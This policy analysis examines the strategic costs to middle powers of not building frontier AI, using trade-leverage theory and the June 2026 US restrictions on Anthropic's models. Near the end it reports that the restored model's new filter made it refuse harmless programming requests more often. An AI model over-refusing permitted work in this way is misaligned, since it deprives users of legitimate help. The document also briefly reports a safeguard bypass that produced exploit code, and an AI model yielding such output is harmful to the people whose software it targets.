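# Strategic costs to middle powers of not developing frontier artificial intelligence

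## What does it mean for a middle power not to develop frontier AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. As of late 2026, firms in the United States and China build these models, and almost every other country uses them on terms it does not set. Many states have never been able to build one because they lack the money, electricity and engineers. A middle power is a state with substantial economic, military or technological power that cannot match the United States or China on its own, such as Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea or Canada. Such a country could at least try to build a frontier model, so its government has to decide whether the attempt is worth funding. That decision became more urgent in June 2026, when a United States order led to the sudden withdrawal of two leading models from users worldwide.

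"Frontier" is a relative term. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is no longer there, although it can still do everything it could then, so a country that wants to be at the frontier has to keep building. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the term to systems such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, SpaceXAI's Grok and Google's Gemini. It excludes narrow AI, meaning software for one kind of job, which security products have used for years. A country can be very good at narrow AI and have no frontier model. The paper calls the United States and China "producer states", shorthand for states whose firms build frontier models.

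Writers disagree about which countries count as middle powers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) uses the term for countries with significant institutions and industry but no capability to develop frontier AI. Under that definition, a middle power that built a frontier model would stop being one, so the definition settles whether a middle power can develop frontier AI, which should be an open question. The broader definition given above avoids this problem.

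A middle power that does not develop frontier AI might lose strategic standing, meaning its ability to protect itself, resist pressure and influence what other states decide. Standing and wealth usually go together, but a country might grow richer by renting excellent foreign models and still find it harder to refuse the government that controls those models.

### The layers of AI production

A frontier model depends on a long chain of other industries, called the AI stack. Nvidia, an American chip company, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Both companies depend on suppliers elsewhere. The American industry needs lithography systems (the machines that print circuits onto silicon), wafers, materials and high-bandwidth memory from Europe,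 Japan and South Korea, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

The chips go into data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling. Engineers then train a model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well across many tasks. Running the trained model to get answers or actions is a separate step called inference. A country that has the hardware can do inference at home without having trained a model itself, if it uses an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the parameters. The last step is building applications, the software through which a hospital or a tax office uses a model.

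Countries are strong in different parts of the AI supply chain. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues that full independence is out of reach and that a middle power may do better to specialise in one part. Energy is one option, and Chatham House thinks it may give middle powers more leverage than any other ingredient. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuels, while Canada, Sweden and Finland have cold climates that cut the cost of cooling data centres.

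*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) draws on earlier research to show that a country can be strong in some layers of AI, such as regulation or applications, and weak in others, such as semiconductors or large-scale cloud computing. It also separates possessing AI resources from being able to use them, since a model may run on domestic soil and still need foreign chips, software and updates. Japan's Noetra project, for example, has investment from 44 companies and organisations and is developing Japanese models for robotics and industry, but Brookings notes that it plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction. A country that does not develop frontier AI is therefore absent from the top end of one layer, but it may hold a strong position in several others, or in none.

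### Who is where in late 2026

Computing power is the most unevenly distributed layer, though the exact shares depend on the measure. By physical location, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10% to China and about 18% to everyone else, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Ownership gives a different split, because American companies also own data centres abroad. By Epoch AI's estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing an index from the Center for a New American Security, put joint American and Chinese control at about 90%. All of these measures leave little for middle powers. Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in high-performance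 computing, but by May 2025 their role in AI clusters was marginal, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*.

Middle powers look slightly stronger in counts of notable models. Stanford HAI, using a list that Epoch AI maintains, credits the United States with 50 such models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and France, Britain and Canada with one each. South Korea's science ministry gives higher figures for the same year, which Brookings repeats: 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. The most likely reason is that Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list, and Stanford HAI used a copy from February 2026. Neither count measures the frontier, because a model can be notable for being highly cited or historically significant, and a small model counts as much as a large one. Dror Poleg adds up the estimated computing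 power used to train the models on Epoch AI's list and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

AI researchers are spread more widely across countries than the development of notable models. Stanford HAI counts AI authors and inventors outside China and finds about 220,500 in the United States, 50,500 in India, 48,500 in Germany, 34,400 in Britain, 31,500 in Canada and 18,800 in France. Switzerland and Singapore have the most relative to population. Germany, Britain, Canada and France together have about three-fifths as many as the United States, yet they produced three notable models in 2025 against fifty. The category is broad, and few people in it could lead a frontier training run, but a shortage of trained people probably cannot explain a gap of that size by itself. The leading research is more concentrated. AI World analysed papers at NeurIPS, one of the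 field's main conferences, and found that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape this research.

Several developers in the second tier, below the frontier, are based in middle powers. France's Mistral is the best funded in Europe. In September 2026, Samsung Electronics led a €3 billion investment in the company, co-led by a European Commission fund, at a valuation above €21 billion (Stanciuc, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, 2026). The title of Mistral's own announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, states its ambition. Brookings is less sure of the company's direction, noting that Mistral still develops models but has also moved into hosting other developers' models and selling regional computing capacity, and that it increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

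Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to companies and governments, signed an agreement on 16 September 2026 to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha. The combined firm will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, 2026). Potter's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (2026) noted that the merger still needed regulators' approval. Cohere is much the larger company. CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, puts Cohere's annual recurring revenue at $240 million and Aleph Alpha's 2023 revenue at under €1 million.

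South Korea has perhaps the most active government programme of the group. Its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project makes domestic consortia compete for public support, and the science ministry says four Korean models from the first half of 2026 have joined Epoch AI's list. Brookings calls the results striking for the resources involved, but says the models do not match the best American and Chinese systems. The United Arab Emirates has energy, capital and a young AI university in Abu Dhabi that AI World singles out among institutions beyond the two leaders. However, it depends on Nvidia and OpenAI for Stargate UAE, its giant data centre.

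Britain does not count as a producer state here, although London is home to Google DeepMind, one of the laboratories behind Gemini. The right to decide who may use the models belongs to an American company, under American law. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million, and Chatham House treats the sale as a failure to keep what British research had nurtured. Stanford HAI lists DeepMind's work under Google when it ranks organisations. Britain still gains a good deal from having the laboratory. Some of the world's best frontier researchers live and pay tax there, spin-off companies form, and officials can easily talk to researchers.

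### Three ways of not building

Abstention means that a country does not build frontier models, which can happen in three ways. The most common is that it never tried. Firms build these models, so in most countries no minister ever decided against building them. No company had the money, and the government did not provide it.

A country can also give up on developing frontier AI after falling behind. Aleph Alpha is an example at the company level. It was one of Germany's hopes for a national model, but according to CFi.CN it has since turned from frontier models to software that helps customers integrate AI. Nobody announced that Germany was giving up on frontier models, and another German firm could still try to develop one. After such a retreat, the engineers and customers remain, and the computing capacity may too.

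A government could also deliberately end or forbid work that its firms were able to continue, for instance because it judged the technology too dangerous. It is hard to name a middle power that has done this. A deliberate stop would differ strategically from the other two paths because the country would keep the ability to resume, at least for a while, and other governments would know that it had chosen to stop.

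France and South Korea currently fit none of these descriptions. Their developers are behind the frontier but still trying to reach it, so both countries offer useful evidence of what an attempt involves for the country making it.

All three kinds of abstention differ from not using AI. A country with no developer of its own can use foreign models in every ministry and factory, or run open-weight models on its own machines, while a country with a good national model may barely use it. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that adapting frontier AI to government and the economy is the race middle powers can win. If a country banned AI from its hospitals and offices, the resulting losses would have nothing to do with who trained the model, so it would be a mistake to attribute them to abstention.

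### Abstention compared with what?

A middle power that does not develop frontier AI faces several risks. A foreign government or company might deny it access to the best models. Its armed forces and cyber defenders might have to work with weaker tools than their opponents have, or with tools that someone else can switch off. Income might flow to the countries where firms build the models. Without comparable models of its own, its government might bargain from a weaker position, both on AI and on other subjects. It might also have less to offer its allies, who could then take less account of its wishes.

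How large these costs look depends heavily on the alternative one has in mind. The tempting comparison sets a country without a frontier model beside the same country with one. But no government can choose to have a frontier model. It can only choose to attempt one, and the attempt may end at the frontier, or somewhere behind it as a fast follower (a developer that stays a fairly steady number of months behind the leaders), or in failure with the money gone. Written out:

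cost of abstention = (p₁ × F) + (p₂ × S) + (p₃ × N) − A

Here F, S and N are the country's strategic standing if it reaches the frontier, ends up as a fast follower or fails, each minus the cost of the attempt. The three p's are the probabilities of those outcomes and add up to one. A is the country's standing if it abstains and spends the same money on something else, such as data centres for inference or air defence.

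In an invented example, abstaining (A) is worth 0, reaching the frontier (F) 100, becoming a fast follower (S) 10, and trying but achieving neither (N) −15. Comparing abstention only with reaching the frontier puts its cost at 100. If the chances of F, S and N are 5%, 35% and 60%, the expected cost of abstaining is −0.5, so abstaining is very slightly better than trying. If the chances are 10%, 40% and 50%, the expected cost is 6.5. A government would struggle to tell these two sets of odds apart in advance.

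Much of the disagreement over middle powers is about these quantities. When the Foundation for American Innovation writes of a race that middle powers "were never going to win", it sets p₁ at zero, so the case for competing depends on whether being a fast follower is worth anything. Brookings gives a reason to doubt that it is, since near-frontier Chinese open-weight models cost very little to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for spending heavily to reproduce another general-purpose model. Chatham House suggests that a single frontier laboratory founded in Britain could be decisive for the country's prospects, which amounts to a very high F. These positions are compatible, because success could be both enormously valuable and very unlikely.

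The comparison must also exclude any loss that a national model would not have prevented. Noetra will depend on Nvidia however good its models are, and even a middle power that trained a frontier model on American chips could still be unable to buy the next generation of them.

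## How does dependence on a foreign supplier become political leverage?

Trade normally benefits both sides, so both lose something if it stops. When one side would lose much more, or would need much longer to find a replacement, the other can ask for political favours in return for continuing to trade. The economist Albert Hirschman set out this idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). A country that rents all its frontier AI from abroad may therefore have to worry about political demands as well as the price.

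### Hirschman's asymmetry

Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain power over smaller neighbours. Imports such as fuel and metals made Germany stronger directly, which he called the supply effect. His more original idea was the influence effect. Any government can stop its own firms from trading with a particular country. If a stoppage would hurt that country, its leaders have a reason to stay on good terms with that government, even if nobody makes a threat.

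The strength of this effect depends on how much the dependent country gains from the trade, and how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it. A customer that could buy the same goods elsewhere next week has little reason to make concessions. Hirschman also noticed that firms that depend on the trade will lobby their own government to keep the foreign partner happy. In AI, these might be banks and software companies that have built a foreign model into their products.

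Both sides lose when trade stops, so leverage comes from the difference between their losses. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for one or two per cent of Germany's, so a break would have been disastrous for Bulgaria but only a minor problem for Germany.

Economists took little notice of the 1945 book when it appeared. According to the opinion article *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, it received one brief summary in a political science journal and was then largely forgotten until "geoeconomics" came back into fashion. Researchers can now test the book's predictions with detailed trade data. David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton measured how much power countries could exert by threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China has outsized influence over its partners, while the United States has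 less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). A large economy is therefore not enough to give a country leverage.

Hirschman later criticised his own theory, in his 1978 article *Beyond asymmetry*, for treating dependence as too permanent. The small country gives the relationship far more attention than the large one does, so it may work harder to escape than the large country works to keep it dependent.

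### Hubs, chokepoints and surveillance

Hirschman's theory is mainly about pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) instead examines the global networks that carry money, information and goods. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, many services become more useful as more people join, and the busiest firms learn fastest. Once a hub exists, a single user gains little by leaving it, because everyone else is still there.

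A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also deny others use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines the general condition as one in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

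SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send each other payment instructions, shows how a hub forms without anyone planning it. In the 1970s the bank that became Citibank was developing its own messaging system. Other American and European banks feared depending on it, so they founded SWIFT as a cooperative with headquarters near Brussels. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and nearly every bank in the world depended on it.

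To use a hub for coercion, Farrell and Newman argue, a state must control the hub and also have laws and agencies that let it give orders to the company running it. Those laws and agencies may permit surveillance but not exclusion, which means cutting others off from the hub, or the reverse. They argue that the United States could obtain information from internet companies but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off the internet. European privacy laws make surveillance harder for European governments. Where several states share control of a hub, they may have to agree before any of them can use it against others. Farrell and Newman expected the United States and its allies to be able to use financial hubs for both surveillance and exclusion, so long as they agreed.

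Woodward and Rogoyski think Farrell and Newman's theory fits AI, although they point out that the hub in AI is a handful of products and the cloud services behind them, whereas Farrell and Newman studied networks. The difference matters because Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. Unlike a bank leaving SWIFT, a company that switches from one American model to another does not lose touch with its customers. But its new supplier answers to the same government. The chokepoint in AI therefore depends more on how few countries the suppliers are in than on the position of any one firm.

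The legal condition is easier to judge, since the June 2026 restrictions showed that the US government could order a developer to withhold a model already in use. Surveillance is also possible, because documents that officials send to a model in a foreign data centre pass through a foreign company's machines. How much that company's government may see depends on its country's laws and on the contract.

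Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who developed the theory of interdependence that Farrell and Newman criticise, argued that networks would have several hubs and become less lopsided as gaps filled in over time. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves in the short to medium term. The eventual arrival of competitors does little to help a government facing a cut-off this year, but it matters a good deal to one deciding whether to spend ten years building an alternative.

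### A bargaining example

Suppose a country uses a foreign model throughout its economy and the supplier's government threatens to cut off access. The numbers here are invented. The country would lose €100 million a month for the 12 months it needed to get a substitute, or €1,200 million in total. The supplier would lose €10 million a month in sales, or €600 million over five years, because the customer would not come back.

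Both sides would prefer a deal to a cut-off. If they share the benefit of avoiding one equally, which is a standard assumption in bargaining theory, the user makes a concession worth half the difference between the two losses:

concession = (user's total loss − supplier's total loss) ÷ 2

Here that comes to €300 million. The concession could be money, or it could be a vote in an international body or a change to a digital tax that the user's government values at that amount. The user can reduce the amount by preparing. It might keep an open-weight model ready on its own hardware, which would handle some of the tasks and cut the monthly loss to €60 million. It might sign a standby contract with a supplier in a third country, which would halve the time needed to switch.

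| User's preparation | Loss per month (€m) | Months to substitute | User's total loss (€m) | Supplier's total loss (€m) | Concession (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 12 | 1,200 | 600 | 300 |
| Open-weight model on standby | 60 | 12 | 720 | 600 | 60 |
| Standby contract elsewhere | 100 | 6 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Both | 60 | 6 | 360 | 600 | −120 |

In the last row, the supplier has more to lose, so the user could ask for a concession, such as a lower price. The user still has no frontier model of its own and has only improved its outside option, which is what it is left with if the relationship breaks down.

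The equal split is a generous assumption for the user. If the supplier's government could make one final demand and convince everyone that it would carry out its threat, an unprepared user would accept anything costing less than €1,200 million. Preparation lowers that ceiling to €360 million. But the user may doubt the threat, because carrying it out after a refusal would cost the supplier money and gain it nothing directly, unless the supplier expects the user to give in later or wants other customers to take notice.

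With AI, the company loses the sales while its government receives the concession. If the government gives the company's lost revenue only a tenth of its full weight, the loss it counts falls from €600 million to €60 million, and the concession from an unprepared user rises to €570 million. The company's commercial interest in keeping its customers therefore protects them only to the extent that its government shares that interest.

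### Do arms suppliers get what they ask for?

The arms trade is a useful test of the theory, because if dependence makes buyers obey suppliers anywhere, it should do so there. A few countries make the most advanced weapons, buyers need spare parts and training for decades, and the supplier's government controls exports.

Sislin (1994), in *Arms as Influence*, coded 191 attempts by the United States to use arms transfers to influence recipients between 1950 and 1992 as successes or failures, and tested sixteen possible explanations with logit regression. Attempts were more likely to succeed when the United States supplied a larger share of the recipient's weapons, as Hirschman would have predicted. Success was also more likely when the United States offered promises or rewards, tried to influence the recipient's foreign policy, dealt with a civilian government, or acted in the first half of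 the Cold War, when American power was greater.

The sample contains only cases where Washington tried to use its influence. It leaves out any government that dropped a policy before Washington acted because it expected trouble, which is how Hirschman thought influence often worked. Counting attempts could therefore understate the power of suppliers, or overstate it if Washington mostly asked for things it expected to get.

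*Bang for the Buck?*, a later study by Tessman and Sullivan, examined the whole relationship between the United States and recipients of its military aid, using data on their cooperation from 1990 to 2004. It compared three theories. In the "arms for influence" theory, more aid produces more cooperation. In the "lonely superpower" theory, recipients defy Washington to avoid looking like puppets. In the "reverse leverage" theory, the patron needs something from the client, such as bases or intelligence, and the client can therefore ignore the patron's wishes. Because aid and cooperation can affect each other, the study used simultaneous equations, which estimate both effects together. It also used models that account for Washington not choosing recipients at random.

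With limited exceptions, the results supported reverse leverage, meaning that more aid led to less cooperation. *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, Sullivan's summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, adds that countries receiving aid cooperated less than countries receiving none. Some recipients cooperated more as aid rose, but formal allies were less likely to do so. Washington did not punish defiance either, and often increased aid after a recipient cooperated less and reduced it after a recipient cooperated more.

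These findings do not refute Hirschman, because if the supplier never cuts anyone off, the data cannot show what a cut-off would achieve. They do show that a state can have a lot of potential leverage and hardly use it, because it needs something from the other side. Washington gave Pakistan billions of dollars while Pakistan's military kept ties with militants who were killing American soldiers, because Washington had no other partner in the same place. Military aid is also a gift, often to a country with a useful location, whereas most AI customers pay. A middle power that provides nothing the supplier needs should not expect the supplier to be as tolerant.

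Some client states get more out of a great power by appealing to friendship and past promises. *Arms for influence?*, a study of American arms sales, calls this "loyalty coercion". Refusing a loyal friend makes the great power look unreliable to its other friends. The study finds that arms transfers did not give the United States leverage over its partners and instead gave them openings to influence it. The same tactic could help a close ally of a state that produces frontier AI, but would be less useful to a country with a cooler relationship.

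### Three recent cut-offs

In March 2025 the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued publicly in the White House. American officials wanted Ukraine to commit to peace talks. Ukraine used American intelligence to choose targets and detect incoming missiles, and could not fully replace it. Maxar, an American satellite company, confirmed that the government had also suspended Ukraine's access to a programme supplying commercial satellite images. On 11 March, about a week after the intelligence pause began, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States restored both military aid and intelligence sharing.

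This is close to Hirschman's extreme case, since Ukraine was losing lives every day while the United States was losing very little. The pause probably does not explain the whole concession, because Zelensky had already said on 4 March that Ukraine was ready to negotiate, and he had other reasons to repair the relationship. Washington also got only part of what it wanted, because Russia did not accept the same ceasefire.

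China has used its controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for motors, missiles and other products, even against the United States. China refines around nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, after the United States imposed new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Carmakers soon ran short, and European parts suppliers stopped some production lines, although the dispute was between China and the United States. China announced much wider controls in October, then suspended them for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month. The United States halved a 20% tariff and suspended, also for a year, a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

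China thus obtained real but temporary concessions from the world's largest economy by withholding a product that makes up a tiny share of trade. The American government has since invested in domestic mining and magnet production, but such projects take years. Japan began diversifying after a dispute with China disrupted its supplies in 2010, and more than a decade later it still bought over half its rare earths from China.

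American sanctions on Iran show how a cut-off can affect allies. In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement and restored sanctions. Farrell and Newman describe how many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence in the United States. Washington wanted European companies to leave Iran, but Britain, France and Germany wanted them to be able to stay. Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". The companies left anyway, because losing access to American finance would have cost them more than losing their business in Iran. SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks that November, despite European opposition to the sanctions. Agreement among the states that share a hub such as SWIFT may therefore matter less than Farrell and Newman's theory suggests, if the hub's owners depend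 on the American market.

The three European governments then set up a payment channel called INSTEX so that firms could trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction before they closed it in 2023, and it did not protect companies that were still exposed to American penalties elsewhere. The United States did not get everything it wanted either. European governments stayed in the nuclear agreement, and Iran did not accept the broader deal that Trump had demanded.

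### What holds suppliers back

A supplier that cuts off a customer gives that customer a reason to leave for good and gives other customers a reason to prepare. As Woodward and Rogoyski write, "Coercion invites exit." Sometimes the possibility of being cut off is enough. Europe built its own satellite navigation system because the United States could deny access to GPS. Before the First World War, Britain controlled most of the world's undersea telegraph cables, so Germany tried to develop wireless communication as a way around them.

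A country refused American weapons does not always buy from a rival supplier. American officials often assume that it will, but the Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* argues that this assumption deserves more scrutiny. An air force trained on American jets cannot change supplier quickly. *The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, studies how Iraq and Pakistan responded when patrons curtailed their arms supplies during the Cold War. It finds that a client's response depends on whether another supplier can meet its needs and whether it believes the patron cares about its security. The client may give in, bargain, endure the shortage or diversify. Clients sometimes talk of changing supplier only to get better terms from the current one.

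Suppliers also lose money when they cut off a customer. When Congress tried to cancel arms sales to Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, Trump objected that "we would be punishing ourselves", according to the Cato Institute. AI developers could make a similar complaint. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the leading laboratories as commercially fragile because they have borrowed and invested far ahead of their earnings. Losing a large foreign market could reduce their income and frighten their investors. Whether this restrains a government depends on how much it cares about the companies' losses, as in the bargaining example.

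The form this leverage takes also depends on what the producer state wants. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes several possible strategies. A government that sees advanced AI mainly as a weapon would share it only with a few trusted partners. A government that wants market share would avoid open cut-offs and adjust supply subtly, as oil exporters have done. It could also offer access in exchange for natural resources or manufacturing capacity, provided the buyer stayed away from the producer's rival. In each case, the producer would have more leverage if the best models were far ahead of those anyone can obtain. If competitors could copy a model and release it within months, withholding it would achieve little.

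Threats against allies are probably rarer than threats against adversaries, but no weaker. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner argued that governments are reluctant to sanction friends, but that friends concede more when sanctioned. An adversary expects further conflict and fears that conceding now will weaken it next time, while an ally worries less about this. A government can therefore have considerable private influence over its allies even if it rarely threatens them in public.

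All these restraints depend on the supplier wanting something from the user. A government might instead withhold a model because it fears misuse by criminals or enemies, or wants to keep scarce computing power for its own firms. An ally cut off for either reason has no demand to meet, so offering a concession may not restore its access. A better alternative to the supplier's model would still reduce the damage.

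## What did the United States' June 2026 restrictions on AI models show?

In June 2026 the United States government cut its allies off from two leading AI models. It sent the order to the models' developer, Anthropic, after officials heard of a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and most users lost access for about 18 days. Politicians across Europe concluded, correctly, that Washington could cut off an ally's access to AI. The episode is much weaker evidence that Washington would do so to extract a concession, because it asked its allies for nothing.

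### From release to restoration

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 2 June it widened this group. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, says Anthropic was seeking to make amends with European organisations. Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to show their most capable models to the US government before anyone else.

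Anthropic released two models on 9 June: Mythos 5 for selected partners and Fable 5 for the public. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse, which Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then bypassed those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

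The two sides disagree about how serious this was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the flaw minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including China's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. According to press reports cited in Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*, some of the officials involved later came to see the document that prompted the alarm as misleading.

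The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he said he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models.

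The government reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived. The error message contained an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

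On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

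OpenAI ran into a similar problem without a formal order. It had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts.

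| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | Selected partners | Not yet released |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Listed US organisations | Small group of partners |
| From 1 July | General public | Listed US organisations; Anthropic was still negotiating for other partners on 30 June | Small group of partners until clearance on 8 July |

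### A new use for an old legal tool

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the legal publication Just Security.

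An exported chip physically leaves the country, and a copy of a model's weights (its parameters) can leave as a file. But when someone in Paris uses Fable 5, the weights stay on the server, and only a question and an answer cross the border. Treating that exchange as an export was new, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it.

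The letter also applied to foreigners inside the United States, because American law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country, known as a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the concept applies, since a user never sees the model's weights or source code. The government would probably reply that a rival could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay counters that engineers can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version that computers run, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version.

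Rozenshtein finds the government's authority at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out cyberattacks. But one of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which makes it an odd basis for restricting Canadians.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. Even if the customer had a good case, such a lawsuit would give a foreign government little protection, because Anthropic complied within hours and lawsuits take much longer. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review of the controls and that the law did not require one. Such a review might have given the State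 Department a chance to raise the effect on allies.

### From published tiers to an unpublished framework

The United States had tried a more orderly approach in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe. The rule put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to American technology, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and everyone else faced caps on how much computing power they could import. The rule also placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, with a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations used in training.

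Allies in the middle tier complained. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it.

A close ally would have been better off under the diffusion rule than under Lutnick's June letter. It would have known its tier in advance and had time to plan, and the rule's control on weights would not have affected customers who only send questions to an American server. The letter had no tiers, so a British hospital needed the same kind of licence as a company in China. But a new president can scrap a published rule, and the eighteen favoured countries kept their status for only four months.

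The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a different system, in which the government reviews models before release. It gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models were capable enough to be "covered", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The developer of a covered model would give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry had wanted 14.

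Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. It argues that every developer saw what happened to Anthropic ten days after the order, and that this made OpenAI cautious about GPT-5.6. OpenAI did not want the delay, which supports this view, but the company might also have had other reasons to want good relations with the government.

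The administration finished the framework around the end of July but has not published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents. On 30 October the government told the group that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and that all were exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain could lose the early look at new models that its AI Security Institute had with Fable 5.

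### What users lost and how allies reacted

There seems to be no published estimate of what the withdrawal cost users. Anthropic said that Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses using the models in their daily operations had to stop mid-task, and that they usually had no right to compensation because the supplier was obeying the law.

The losses were probably small for most users, though. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still worked, and many users could switch within minutes. In terms of the earlier bargaining example, the monthly damage was only the difference between the best model and the second best. Losing every American model at once, or one that a country's hospitals had used for years, would be far worse, and the June episode does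 not show how much damage that would do.

Organisations using Mythos 5 for cyber defence probably lost more. According to Anthropic, no other model was as good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Foreign organisations also had to wait longer than the Americans on Lutnick's list. Fable 5 was slightly less useful when it returned, because Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also made the model refuse harmless requests more often during routine programming.

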